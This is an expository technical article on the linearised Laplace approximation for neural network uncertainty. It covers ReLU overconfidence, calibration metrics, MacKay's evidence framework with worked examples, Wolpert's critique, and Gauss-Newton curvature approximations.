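# The linearised Laplace approximation for neural network uncertainty

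## Weight uncertainty, the Laplace approximation and how calibration is measured

The linearised Laplace approximation puts error bars on the predictions of a trained neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and ordinary training settles on one value for each. The Laplace approximation replaces these single values with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values and wider in directions where changing the weights does little harm to the fit. For prediction, the linearised version replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights, an approximation that is linear in the weights. A short matrix formula then converts the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over outputs.

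*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) traces the Laplace approximation to a memoir that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774, and its use in neural networks to the physicist David MacKay in 1992. MacKay's "evidence framework" also estimated quantities such as the noise level from the training data. Much of the approximation's appeal today is that it needs no retraining, so it works on a network that somebody else trained and put online.

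### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that exponentiates the network's raw outputs (the logits) and divides each result by their sum to give one probability per class. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the average confidence of ResNet-18, a standard image network, after training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. It was 98% on test photographs from the same collection, with an error rate of 5.8%. It was still 84% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 87% on random pixels. A larger network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet did better, with 80% on its own test images and 36–48% on five collections of other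 pictures, though assigning equal probability to every class would give a confidence of only 0.1%.

Part of this high confidence comes from the network's geometry. Most image networks of this type use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is an affine function (linear plus a constant) inside each. If we multiply any input by a growing factor $s$, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows in proportion to $s$. Since the softmax exponentiates these gaps, confidence tends to 1. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction called temperature scaling, only postpones the effect, because the gaps still grow without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence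 predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. When they scaled up random noise, their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 8.1. Images that bright lie outside the valid range of pixel values, so the theorem alone does not explain high confidence on real pictures of house numbers.

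Uncertainty about the weights counteracts this growth. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed theoretically that a Gaussian over the weights prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, and that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights, which takes little computation, is enough. The title slightly overstates the result. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) pointed out that the variance of the output grows only with the square of the distance from the data. Its standard deviation therefore grows at the same rate as the logits, so the ratio of the two levels off and confidence can remain well above chance.

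### Training as a search for the most probable weights

Write $\theta$ for the vector of $P$ weights, $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output at input $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the $N$ training pairs $(x_n, y_n)$. Training with weight decay minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures the misfit on one example and the second term discourages large weights. Each term is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of a probability.

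For regression, suppose that every target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$-\log p(y\mid x,\theta)=\frac{(y-f(x;\theta))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{const},$$

which is squared error. For classification no extra assumption is necessary: the usual cross-entropy loss is already minus the log of the softmax probability of the correct class. The decay term comes from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$ on each weight contributes exactly $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant, and $\alpha$ is the prior precision. (Many training programs average the loss over the examples instead of summing it. A decay coefficient $\lambda$ in such a program corresponds to $\alpha=N\lambda$.)

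Bayes' rule combines the two pieces into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})},\qquad p(\mathcal{D})=\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The numerator is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$ and the denominator does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising the training objective is the same as maximising the posterior. The minimiser $\theta_*$ is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

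Ordinary practice keeps $\theta_*$ and discards the rest of the posterior. Something useful goes with it. Many other weight settings fit the training set almost as well, and they may disagree with $\theta_*$ on an input unlike the training data. As Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, argues, a point estimate has no means of expressing that disagreement. A Bayesian prediction averages over it:

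$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta .$$

For a neural network neither this integral nor the one for $p(\mathcal{D})$ has a closed form, and both run over millions of dimensions.

### The Gaussian at the mode

The Laplace approximation makes the integrals manageable by pretending that $\mathcal{L}$ is a quadratic bowl. Expand it to second order around the MAP estimate:

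$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)+g^\top(\theta-\theta_*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_*),$$

with $g$ the gradient and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both evaluated at $\theta_*$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term vanishes. Negating and exponentiating what remains gives

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_*)\Big).$$

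This is the shape of a Gaussian with mean $\theta_*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, and so

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\mathcal{N}\big(\theta;\,\theta_*,\,H^{-1}\big).$$

The Hessian is the sum of a data part and a prior part, $\alpha I$. If the data part has curvature $\lambda_i$ along one of its principal directions, the approximate posterior variance along that direction is $1/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$. This variance is small when the data constrain the weights tightly, because $\lambda_i is large. If moving the weights along a direction does not change the fit, $\lambda_i=0$ and the variance stays at its prior value of $1/\alpha$. A large network has many such directions, so the choice of $\alpha$ strongly affects the error bars.

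The same expansion yields the missing denominator. The integral of an unnormalised Gaussian is a standard result, and it gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D})\approx-\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)+\frac{P}{2}\log 2\pi-\frac12\log\det H .$$

This quantity is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data under the model with its weights averaged out. It depends on constants that do not affect the location of the mode, so $\mathcal{L}$ must include the full normalising terms of the likelihood and the prior.

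Two conditions in the derivation may not hold for real networks. Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so $g$ is usually not quite zero. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, but a Gaussian cannot have negative variance. Implementations avoid the second problem by replacing the data part of the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation built from the network's first derivatives that never has negative curvature. *Turning neural networks Bayesian*, the documentation of the laplax software library, notes that in the linearised method, this matrix and weight decay together guarantee a valid covariance at any setting of the weights.

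### A success rate from ten trials

A model with one parameter shows every step. Suppose that 8 of 10 independent trials succeed. Let the success probability be $\operatorname{sigmoid}(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, so that $t$ is the log-odds of success, and give $t$ a standard normal prior. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

$$8t-10\log(1+e^{t})-\tfrac12t^2 .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $8-10\operatorname{sigmoid}(t)-t=0$, whose solution is $t_*\approx0.897$. That corresponds to a success probability of 0.71, where the raw frequency is 0.80; the prior has pulled the estimate towards one half. The curvature at the mode, minus the second derivative, is

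$$H=10\operatorname{sigmoid}(t_*)\big(1-\operatorname{sigmoid}(t_*)\big)+1\approx3.06 ,$$

of which 2.06 comes from the data and 1 from the prior. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{3.06}\approx0.57$. A 95% interval for $t$ then runs from about −0.22 to 2.02, or from 0.44 to 0.88 as a success probability.

With a single parameter, the approximation is easy to check by numerical integration. The true posterior has mean 0.94 and standard deviation 0.59. The Gaussian is centred slightly too far left and is slightly too narrow because the true posterior has a longer right tail. For the evidence of one particular sequence of eight successes and two failures, the Laplace formula gives 0.00208 and numerical integration gives 0.00210.

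In this example $H$ is one number, but for ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, it has $6.25\times10^{14}$ entries and would take up about 2,500 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would be even harder than storing it, since the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of weights.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

The ten trials also illustrate the common distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Had 80 of 100 trials succeeded, the standard deviation of $t$ would have been 0.24 instead of 0.57. The uncertainty that shrinks in this way is epistemic, and it comes from limited data. The outcome of the next trial would stay uncertain even if $t$ were known exactly, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The Gaussian over weights represents epistemic uncertainty, while the noise model (the variance $\sigma^2$, or the spread of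 the softmax) represents aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split depends on the model and the features it uses, because a richer model may be able to learn variation that a simpler one represents as noise.

Test sets do not include the correct epistemic uncertainty, so researchers score the predictions instead. The negative log likelihood (NLL) is minus the average log probability, or log density in regression, given to the correct answers. In a two-class problem, a prediction made with 95% confidence has an NLL of 0.05 if it is correct and 3.0 if it is wrong; at 60% confidence, the values are 0.51 and 0.92. A forecaster gets the lowest expected NLL by stating the true probabilities. In regression, error bars that are too wide or too narrow increase the expected NLL. A network can improve its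 NLL by becoming either more accurate or better calibrated, so the score does not measure calibration alone.

Calibration on its own means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the mismatch,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N_{\text{test}}}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\big| ,$$

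where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 51 are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The accuracies are 0.85 and 0.65, the gaps 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$. Put all 100 predictions in one bin and the average confidence is 0.81, the accuracy 0.77 and the ECE only 0.04, since overconfidence in one group now cancels underconfidence in the other. Results computed with different bins are thus hard to compare. A low ECE is also possible without any skill: a classifier that gives every input the overall class frequencies is well calibrated and useless.

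Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which matters more now that models err in both directions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that miscalibration had worsened even as classification errors fell, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models were underconfident instead. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because it was underconfident, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant on held-out examples, reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. Since it removes much of the calibration error on familiar data and takes little compute, a Laplace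 approximation has to be judged against it. Temperature scaling can worsen calibration under heavy image corruption, however. At the highest severity, it raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.034.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are of a kind the training data did not contain. They often have no correct class, and ECE is then meaningless. Researchers usually test how well the model's uncertainty separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. They mix the two, rank them by confidence or another uncertainty score, and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). With confidence as the score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a classifier with 99% confidence on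 every familiar input and 98% on every OOD input would score 1.

The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on its own test set and 80% on images of house numbers, and the AUROC for separating the two by confidence was 0.85. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. When they altered noise images to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.035, because the network was nearly always more confident on the altered noise than on the real photographs.

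## MacKay's evidence framework: error bars and model choice from the full Hessian

MacKay was not the first to derive a network's error bars from its Hessian. In 1991, Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, did so at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where they had a network that read handwritten digits. They put a Gaussian around the trained weights and kept only the diagonal entries $h_{ii}$ of the Hessian, which take little longer to compute than the network's output. If $g_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to weight $i$, the variance of that output is

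$$\sigma_j^2=\sum_i\frac{g_{ji}^2}{\beta\,h_{ii}} .$$

A weight adds a lot of variance if the output is sensitive to it and the data constrain it loosely. The formula already treats the output as a linear function of the weights. Its weak point is $\beta$, a factor that represents overall confidence in the training data. Every error bar scales with $1/\sqrt\beta$, and Denker and LeCun conceded in a footnote that $\beta$ was "not as easily measurable as we would like".

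A method for estimating such constants came from image reconstruction. Recovering a sharp picture from blurred and noisy data requires a penalty on implausible pictures, and a constant sets the strength of that penalty. Gull and Skilling's software, documented in *Quantified Maximum Entropy MemSys5 Users' Manual* (1999), uses such a penalty to reconstruct images and power spectra. Gull (1989), in *Developments in Maximum Entropy Data Analysis*, had derived a Bayesian rule for estimating the constant from the data. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay credited the whole framework to Gull and Skilling and restated it for curve fitting. He applied it to neural networks in a companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992).

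### Three levels of inference

For regression, MacKay's training objective is

$$M(\theta)=\alpha E_W+\beta E_D,\qquad E_W=\tfrac12\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad E_D=\tfrac12\sum_n\big(y_n-f(x_n;\theta)\big)^2 .$$

This is the weight-decay objective from the previous section, with $\beta=1/\sigma^2$ for the inverse noise variance. Bayes' rule then applies three times. Writing $m$ for the model, meaning the architecture together with the form of the prior and the noise, the three steps are

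$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D,\alpha,\beta,m)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta,\beta,m)\,p(\theta\mid\alpha,m)}{p(\mathcal D\mid\alpha,\beta,m)},$$

$$p(\alpha,\beta\mid\mathcal D,m)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid\alpha,\beta,m)\,p(\alpha,\beta\mid m),\qquad p(m\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid m)\,p(m).$$

MacKay's framework first infers the weights for fixed constants, then infers the constants, and finally compares models. The denominator of Bayes' rule at each step is the evidence, which becomes the likelihood in the next step.

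At the first level, the Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $M$. The variance of the output at an input $x$ is $g(x)^\top H^{-1}g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This is Denker and LeCun's formula with the full Hessian in place of its diagonal. It measures uncertainty about the underlying function; a new noisy measurement would have an additional variance of $1/\beta$. The error bars assume that the model is right. In one of MacKay's examples, a data point sits far from a smooth fitted curve, yet the error bars around it stay narrow because the point is an improbable outlier under a model that assigns higher probability to smooth curves.

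### The Occam factor

A model with more parameters can always fit the training data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so we cannot choose between models by their best fit. We can compare them by their evidence instead, because the evidence must sum to one over all possible data sets. A flexible model spreads this probability over many data sets, leaving less for any particular one.

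The Laplace formula for the evidence is a product of two factors:

$$p(\mathcal D\mid m)\approx \underbrace{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_*,m)}_{\text{best-fit likelihood}}\times\underbrace{p(\theta_*\mid m)\,(2\pi)^{P/2}(\det H)^{-1/2}}_{\text{Occam factor}} .$$

With one parameter and a flat prior of width $\Delta_0$, the second term is the width of the posterior divided by $\Delta_0$, which is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data. In a discussion on a statistics blog, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay described the change from prior to posterior as an enormous collapse in the accessible volume.

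The ten trials with eight successes illustrate the trade-off. With a standard normal prior on the log-odds, the likelihood at the mode is 0.00544 and the Occam factor is 0.382, and their product is the evidence, 0.00208. A model without parameters, which fixes the success probability at one half, has an evidence of $2^{-10}=0.00098$, so the data favour the adjustable model by about two to one. With a much vaguer prior on the log-odds, with a standard deviation of 10, the likelihood at the mode rises to 0.00671, but the Occam factor drops to 0.078 and the evidence to about 0.0005, below that of the fixed model. The number of parameters is the same under both priors. The evidence drops because the vaguer prior spreads probability over a wider range of data sets, most of them nearly all successes or nearly all failures.

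Adding parameters does not always lower the evidence. MacKay fitted curves with sums of bell-shaped functions of fixed width. Beyond a certain number, adding more functions left the evidence roughly level, because the denser set could produce hardly any new curves. Polynomials do become more flexible as their degree increases, and their evidence rose steeply to a maximum and then declined gently.

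### Estimating the two constants

For a given model, the log evidence for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is

$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\alpha,\beta)=-\alpha E_W-\beta E_D-\tfrac12\log\det H+\tfrac P2\log\alpha+\tfrac N2\log\beta-\tfrac N2\log2\pi ,$$

with $E_W$ and $E_D$ evaluated at the trained weights and $N$ the number of measured target values. One could search for the maximum by brute force, but setting the derivatives to zero gives more insight. Write $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of the data part of the Hessian, so that those of $H$ are $\lambda_i+\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ vanishes when

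$$2\alpha E_W=P-\alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}\equiv\gamma .$$

Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 in directions where the data constrain the weights much more tightly than the prior does, and close to 0 where the prior does nearly all the work. MacKay called $\gamma$ the number of well-determined parameters. The derivative with respect to $\beta$ gives $2\beta E_D=N-\gamma$ in the same way. Together these yield two update rules:

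$$\alpha\leftarrow\frac{\gamma}{2E_W},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\frac{N-\gamma}{2E_D}.$$

Both are ordinary variance estimates. The prior variance $1/\alpha$ is the sum of the squared weights divided by $\gamma$, the effective number of weights, because the remaining $P-\gamma$ are near zero and add almost nothing to the sum. The noise variance $1/\beta$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $N-\gamma$, because each well-determined parameter fits about one unit of noise. Classical least squares would subtract $P$ instead of $\gamma$, which gives a negative variance when a network has more weights than data. The derivation is exact if the output is linear in the weights, but for a neural network it ignores how the curvature of the data term changes with the weights.

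A toy problem from MacKay's 1996 paper *Hyperparameters* illustrates the rule. Four widgets each have an unknown property, and noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1 give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The prior on the true values is Gaussian with unknown precision $\alpha$. Every $\lambda_i$ is 1, so each estimate is the measurement divided by $1+\alpha$, and $\gamma=4/(1+\alpha)$. Starting from $\alpha=1$, we get $\gamma=2$ and estimates whose squares sum to 9.04, so the new $\alpha$ is 0.22. The next two rounds give 0.135 and 0.126, and $\alpha$ converges to 0.124, with $\gamma=3.56$. The estimates are then about ±2.8 and ±2.5, each with an error bar of 0.9.

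In practice, one alternates between training the weights and updating the constants. This requires no validation set, and there can be many constants because each has its own update.

### Choosing between curves

*Bayesian Interpolation* applied this framework to two artificial data sets with one input and one output, one with sharp corners and one smooth. MacKay fixed $\beta$ at its true value and optimised $\alpha$ for each model. The table gives the natural logarithm of the evidence for the best version of each family. Only differences within a column are meaningful.

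| Model | Data with corners | Smooth data |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | −47 | 23.8 |
| Gaussian basis functions | −28.8 | 27.1 |
| Cauchy basis functions | −18.9 | 25.7 |
| Splines | −5.6 | 22.1 |
| Hermite functions | −66 | 42.2 |
| Neural network | −12.6 | 25.7 |

The smooth data came from a Hermite function with three coefficients, and that model had the highest evidence. Its log evidence was 15 higher than the next best model's, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. The neural networks, with 25 and 19 weights, did respectably on both data sets, though MacKay called those figures preliminary.

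A short proof explains why a true model should win on average. If model 1 generated the data, the expected difference in log evidence between it and model 2 is

$$\int p(\mathcal D\mid m_1)\log\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid m_1)}{p(\mathcal D\mid m_2)}\,d\mathcal D ,$$

which is never negative. The result also provides a test for software: simulate data from each of two models, and if the computed evidence favours the wrong one on average, the program is faulty. The proof assumes, however, that one of the candidates is true. When all of them are wrong, a high evidence does not guarantee good predictions.

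For the data with corners and a model of 60 Cauchy functions, the evidence peaked at $\alpha=2.5$, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0. The values of $\alpha$ that minimised the error on two separate test sets were further apart than the ends of this interval, even though each test set was more than twice the size of the 37-point training set. MacKay saw this as an advantage of the evidence, since it located $\alpha$ more precisely than held-out data did. But the test error was nearly flat over about three orders of magnitude of $\alpha$, so this experiment was a weak test of whether maximising the evidence gives a good value.

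### The robot arm

The companion paper moved to networks that predict the position of a robot arm's hand from its two joint angles:

$$y_1=2.0\cos x_1+1.3\cos(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=2.0\sin x_1+1.3\sin(x_1+x_2).$$

MacKay generated 200 training pairs and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the outputs. He trained networks with one hidden layer, varying the number of hidden units and the random starting weights, and obtained about 100 solutions, each with its own $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and evidence. The evidence was highest for networks with 10 to 12 hidden units, which have 52 to 62 weights. Training error alone would not have revealed this optimum, because larger networks can keep fitting more of the noise.

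At first, solutions with high evidence did not reliably have low test error on new positions. *Bayesian Interpolation* lists several harmless reasons for such a mismatch. A test set is finite, so the error measured on it is noisy. Test error usually measures only the best-fitting function, while the evidence depends on the whole posterior around it. Two models can also have the same best fit but different Occam factors. The remaining possible reason is that the prior describes the problem poorly, and MacKay concluded that this was the case here.

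The culprit was the single decay constant. If we express the hand's position in centimetres instead of metres, the weights into the output units must grow a hundredfold, while those into the hidden units can stay as they were. A prior that forces both kinds to have the same typical size depends on an arbitrary choice of units. MacKay therefore gave separate constants to three classes: the weights from inputs to hidden units, the biases of the hidden units, and the weights and biases of the outputs. The update rule carries over to each class $c$,

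$$\alpha_c\leftarrow\frac{\gamma_c}{2E_{W,c}},\qquad \gamma_c=P_c-\alpha_c\,\mathrm{Tr}_c\,H^{-1},$$

where $P_c$ is the number of weights in the class, $E_{W,c}$ is half the sum of their squares and the trace runs over that class only. The evidence under this second prior was higher, and it now tracked the test error well.

Something similar had happened with Gull's image reconstructions. When Gull used the Bayesian value of the constant, the pictures were unsatisfactory, which exposed the weakness of the prior and led to a search for better ones. MacKay considered such failures the most useful product of the method. If MacKay had tuned $\alpha$ on held-out data from the beginning, the single-constant prior might have looked adequate.

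In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, Wolpert objected that MacKay had revised the prior while looking at the test set and then reported agreement with that same test set. He argued that using a separate validation set would have been legitimate, but that anyone who trusts a validation set could simply choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation. The objection about the test set is fair, and it weakens the reported agreement as evidence for the method. It does not affect the comparison of the two priors, which used only the training data.

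### How much curvature the calculation needs

The robot arm also showed which shortcuts in the Hessian were safe. The diagonal approximation of Denker and LeCun proved inadequate, since weights in a network compensate for one another. A two-weight example makes the problem visible:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal alone gives a variance of 0.2 whether an output depends on the difference of the two weights or on their sum. The true variance is 2 for the difference and 0.105 for the sum, so the error bars can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the input.

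A second shortcut, the outer-product approximation, is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error. MacKay found it good enough for computing $\gamma$ but not for the evidence, which contains a determinant, the product of all the eigenvalues. Suppose that a network has 80 well-determined directions with $\lambda_i=100\alpha$ and that the approximation makes each $\lambda_i$ 10% too small. This lowers $\gamma$ by only 0.09, because each of its terms stays close to 1. The errors in $\frac12\log\det H$ add up to about 4.2, which inflates the evidence by a factor of about 65. A crude Hessian is therefore much safer for setting the decay constants than for ranking architectures.

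Even with the exact Hessian, the Gaussian approximation deteriorated when there were fewer than about 3 data points per parameter. The training set had 400 measured values, counting both coordinates of the hand, or 6 to 8 per weight for the best networks. Most modern image networks have fewer than 3 data points per weight. ResNet-50, for instance, has far more weights than the roughly 1.3 million labelled images in its usual training set. But MacKay found this threshold on one small problem, so it is little guide to how quickly the approximation gets worse elsewhere.

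A neural network also has many minima, whereas the Laplace approximation describes only one. Some of these minima are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units with their connections leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, since tanh is an odd function. A network with $h$ such units therefore has $2^h\,h!$ equivalent minima, and MacKay multiplied the evidence by this number. A network with ten units has 3.7 billion equivalent minima and one with twelve has 528 times as many, so the factor matters when we compare networks of different sizes. We can ignore it for prediction, because equivalent minima give the same output.

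MacKay treated minima that represent different functions as separate models, each with its own constants and its own Gaussian. One can then rank the solutions by evidence or approximate the posterior by a sum of Gaussians. Both approaches cover only the minima that the training runs found.

### Optimise the decay constant or integrate it out?

The update rules pick one value of $\alpha$ and proceed as though it were known. Wolpert objected that this is unnecessary. Probability theory prescribes averaging over an unknown constant, and here the average has a closed form. If all positive values of $\alpha$ are equally plausible, the prior on the weights becomes

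$$p(\theta)=\int p(\theta\mid\alpha)\,p(\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\propto\;\Big(\sum_i\theta_i^2\Big)^{-(P/2+1)} .$$

The formula is the same for every data set and requires no iteration or Hessian. The density grows without limit as the weights approach zero, while the likelihood there stays finite. When the noise level is known, the most probable weights are therefore all exactly zero, whatever the data. Wolpert called this answer silly and blamed the choice of prior, but insisted that it was correct for that prior. The evidence procedure gives a different answer, and the difference must then be entirely approximation error. Capping $\alpha$ at some large value only moves the peak slightly away from zero.

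Wolpert also disputed the idea that the prior can be chosen from the data. The averaged prior above does not depend on the data, so picking $\alpha$ afterwards only replaces it with a data-dependent approximation, and somebody still had to make a subjective choice. *Bayesian Interpolation* had conceded that the real prior is the whole ensemble over $\alpha$, and defended using a single value as an approximation that works when the posterior over $\alpha$ has one sharp peak. Wolpert showed that a sharp peak is not sufficient, and complained that nobody had checked the full conditions for any particular network.

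MacKay's reply, in *Hyperparameters*, was based on the difference between probability density and probability mass. In a Gaussian with unit variance in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell about 31.6 from the centre, but the density at the centre is about $10^{217}$ times that at the shell. If we average over many values of $\alpha$, the narrowest Gaussians contribute an enormous spike of density near zero that holds very little mass. Maximising the averaged posterior finds this spike, and a Gaussian fitted there misses most of the mass.

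The widget example illustrates this. Suppose there are four unmeasured widgets besides the four measured ones. Learning that they exist gives no information about the measured widgets, so the estimates for those should not change. The evidence procedure leaves them unchanged because the new parameters have $\lambda_i=0$, add nothing to $\gamma$, and leave $\alpha$ at 0.124. MacKay then integrated over $\alpha$ first, with a prior that let the standard deviation of the widgets range from 0.1 to 10, and maximised the result. The effective $\alpha$ rose to 79.2, and the estimates for the measured widgets fell from about 2.8 and 2.5 to 0.040 and 0.035, with error bars of 0.11. Large networks resemble the case with unmeasured widgets because they have many directions that the data do not determine.

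For models that are linear in the weights, MacKay also bounded the error made by fixing $\alpha$. The posterior uncertainty of $\log\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$, so even three well-determined parameters fix $\alpha$ to within a factor of about $e$. Given a single sharp peak in $\alpha$, the predicted means and variances are nearly right once $\gamma$ is large. The exception is the direction along which the best weights grow or shrink as $\alpha$ changes, where the variance comes out too small. An extra term in the covariance,

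$$\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\theta'\theta'^{\top},\qquad \theta'=\frac{\partial\theta_*}{\partial\log\alpha},$$

corrects it.

The reply shows that optimising $\alpha$ is the better choice in practice if the purpose is to fit a Gaussian and predict with it. Wolpert's integral is still exact, and there is good reason to average over $\alpha$ as well when sampling from the full posterior. MacKay agreed that integrating over everything would be ideal. He advised integrating over as many variables as possible, and a network has far more weights than decay constants, so the weights should be integrated out first. Unlike the widget example, the error bounds do not automatically apply to neural networks, because their proof requires a Gaussian posterior for each value of $\alpha$.

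### What it took to run on larger networks

*Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes how MacKay applied the framework to an energy-forecasting competition that ran from December 1992 to April 1993. The main task was to predict a building's electricity, cooling and heating from weather and calendar data. MacKay gave every input its own decay constant, so that the updates could drive the weights from irrelevant inputs towards zero, a method known as automatic relevance determination. Each network had 4 to 8 hidden units and 28 decay constants, and took about a day to train on a Sun 4 workstation. MacKay trained about twenty networks for each target and averaged the best ones, and the entry won by a wide margin.

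The separate constants explain only part of the success. When MacKay continued training with the ordinary three constants, errors on the validation data mostly rose, by 5% to 30%. The differences were smaller on the competition's test data, and the networks with three constants did better on heating, with a relative error of 14.2% against 15.2%. MacKay also dropped the third level of inference, which he had used for the robot arm. Computing the evidence of whole models "proved problematic", so he ranked them by validation error instead.

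These networks had at most a few hundred weights, few enough to compute $H^{-1}$ explicitly. A network with a thousand times as many weights requires a million times the memory for $H$ and a billion times the arithmetic to invert it. Updating $\alpha$ takes somewhat less computation than the evidence, because it requires only the trace of $H^{-1}$. Skilling had shown how to estimate a trace from random vectors in time proportional to $P^2$, but even that is prohibitive for a network the size of ResNet-50. MacKay's companion paper gives an even faster "quick and dirty" rule, which replaces $\gamma$ by $P$ and uses no Hessian. This rule over-regularises when many weights are undetermined, as the example of the unmeasured widgets shows.

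## Approximating the curvature: Gauss-Newton, diagonal and Kronecker-factored matrices

For large networks, implementations usually replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which leaves out the network's second derivatives. The GGN is as large as the Hessian, so they also keep only part of it or compress it.

### Dropping the residual term

Let $J_n$ be the Jacobian at training input $x_n$, the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Applying the chain rule twice to the data part of the loss gives

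$$\nabla^2_\theta\sum_n\ell\big(y_n,f(x_n;\theta)\big)=\underbrace{\sum_nJ_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n}_{\text{GGN}}+\sum_n\sum_c r_{nc}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n;\theta).$$

Here $r_n$ contains the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs $f_c$, and $\Lambda_n$ contains the second derivatives. For squared error with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $\Lambda_n=1/\sigma^2$ and $r_n=(f-y_n)/\sigma^2$. For a softmax with class probabilities $p$, $\Lambda_n=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ and $r_n=p-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In both cases $r_n$ is proportional to the residual, the prediction minus the target.

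The GGN keeps the first sum and drops the second. Along any direction $v$, its curvature is $\sum_n(J_nv)^\top\Lambda_n(J_nv)$, which cannot be negative because both losses are convex functions of the outputs. If the network were linear in its weights, the GGN would be the exact Hessian.

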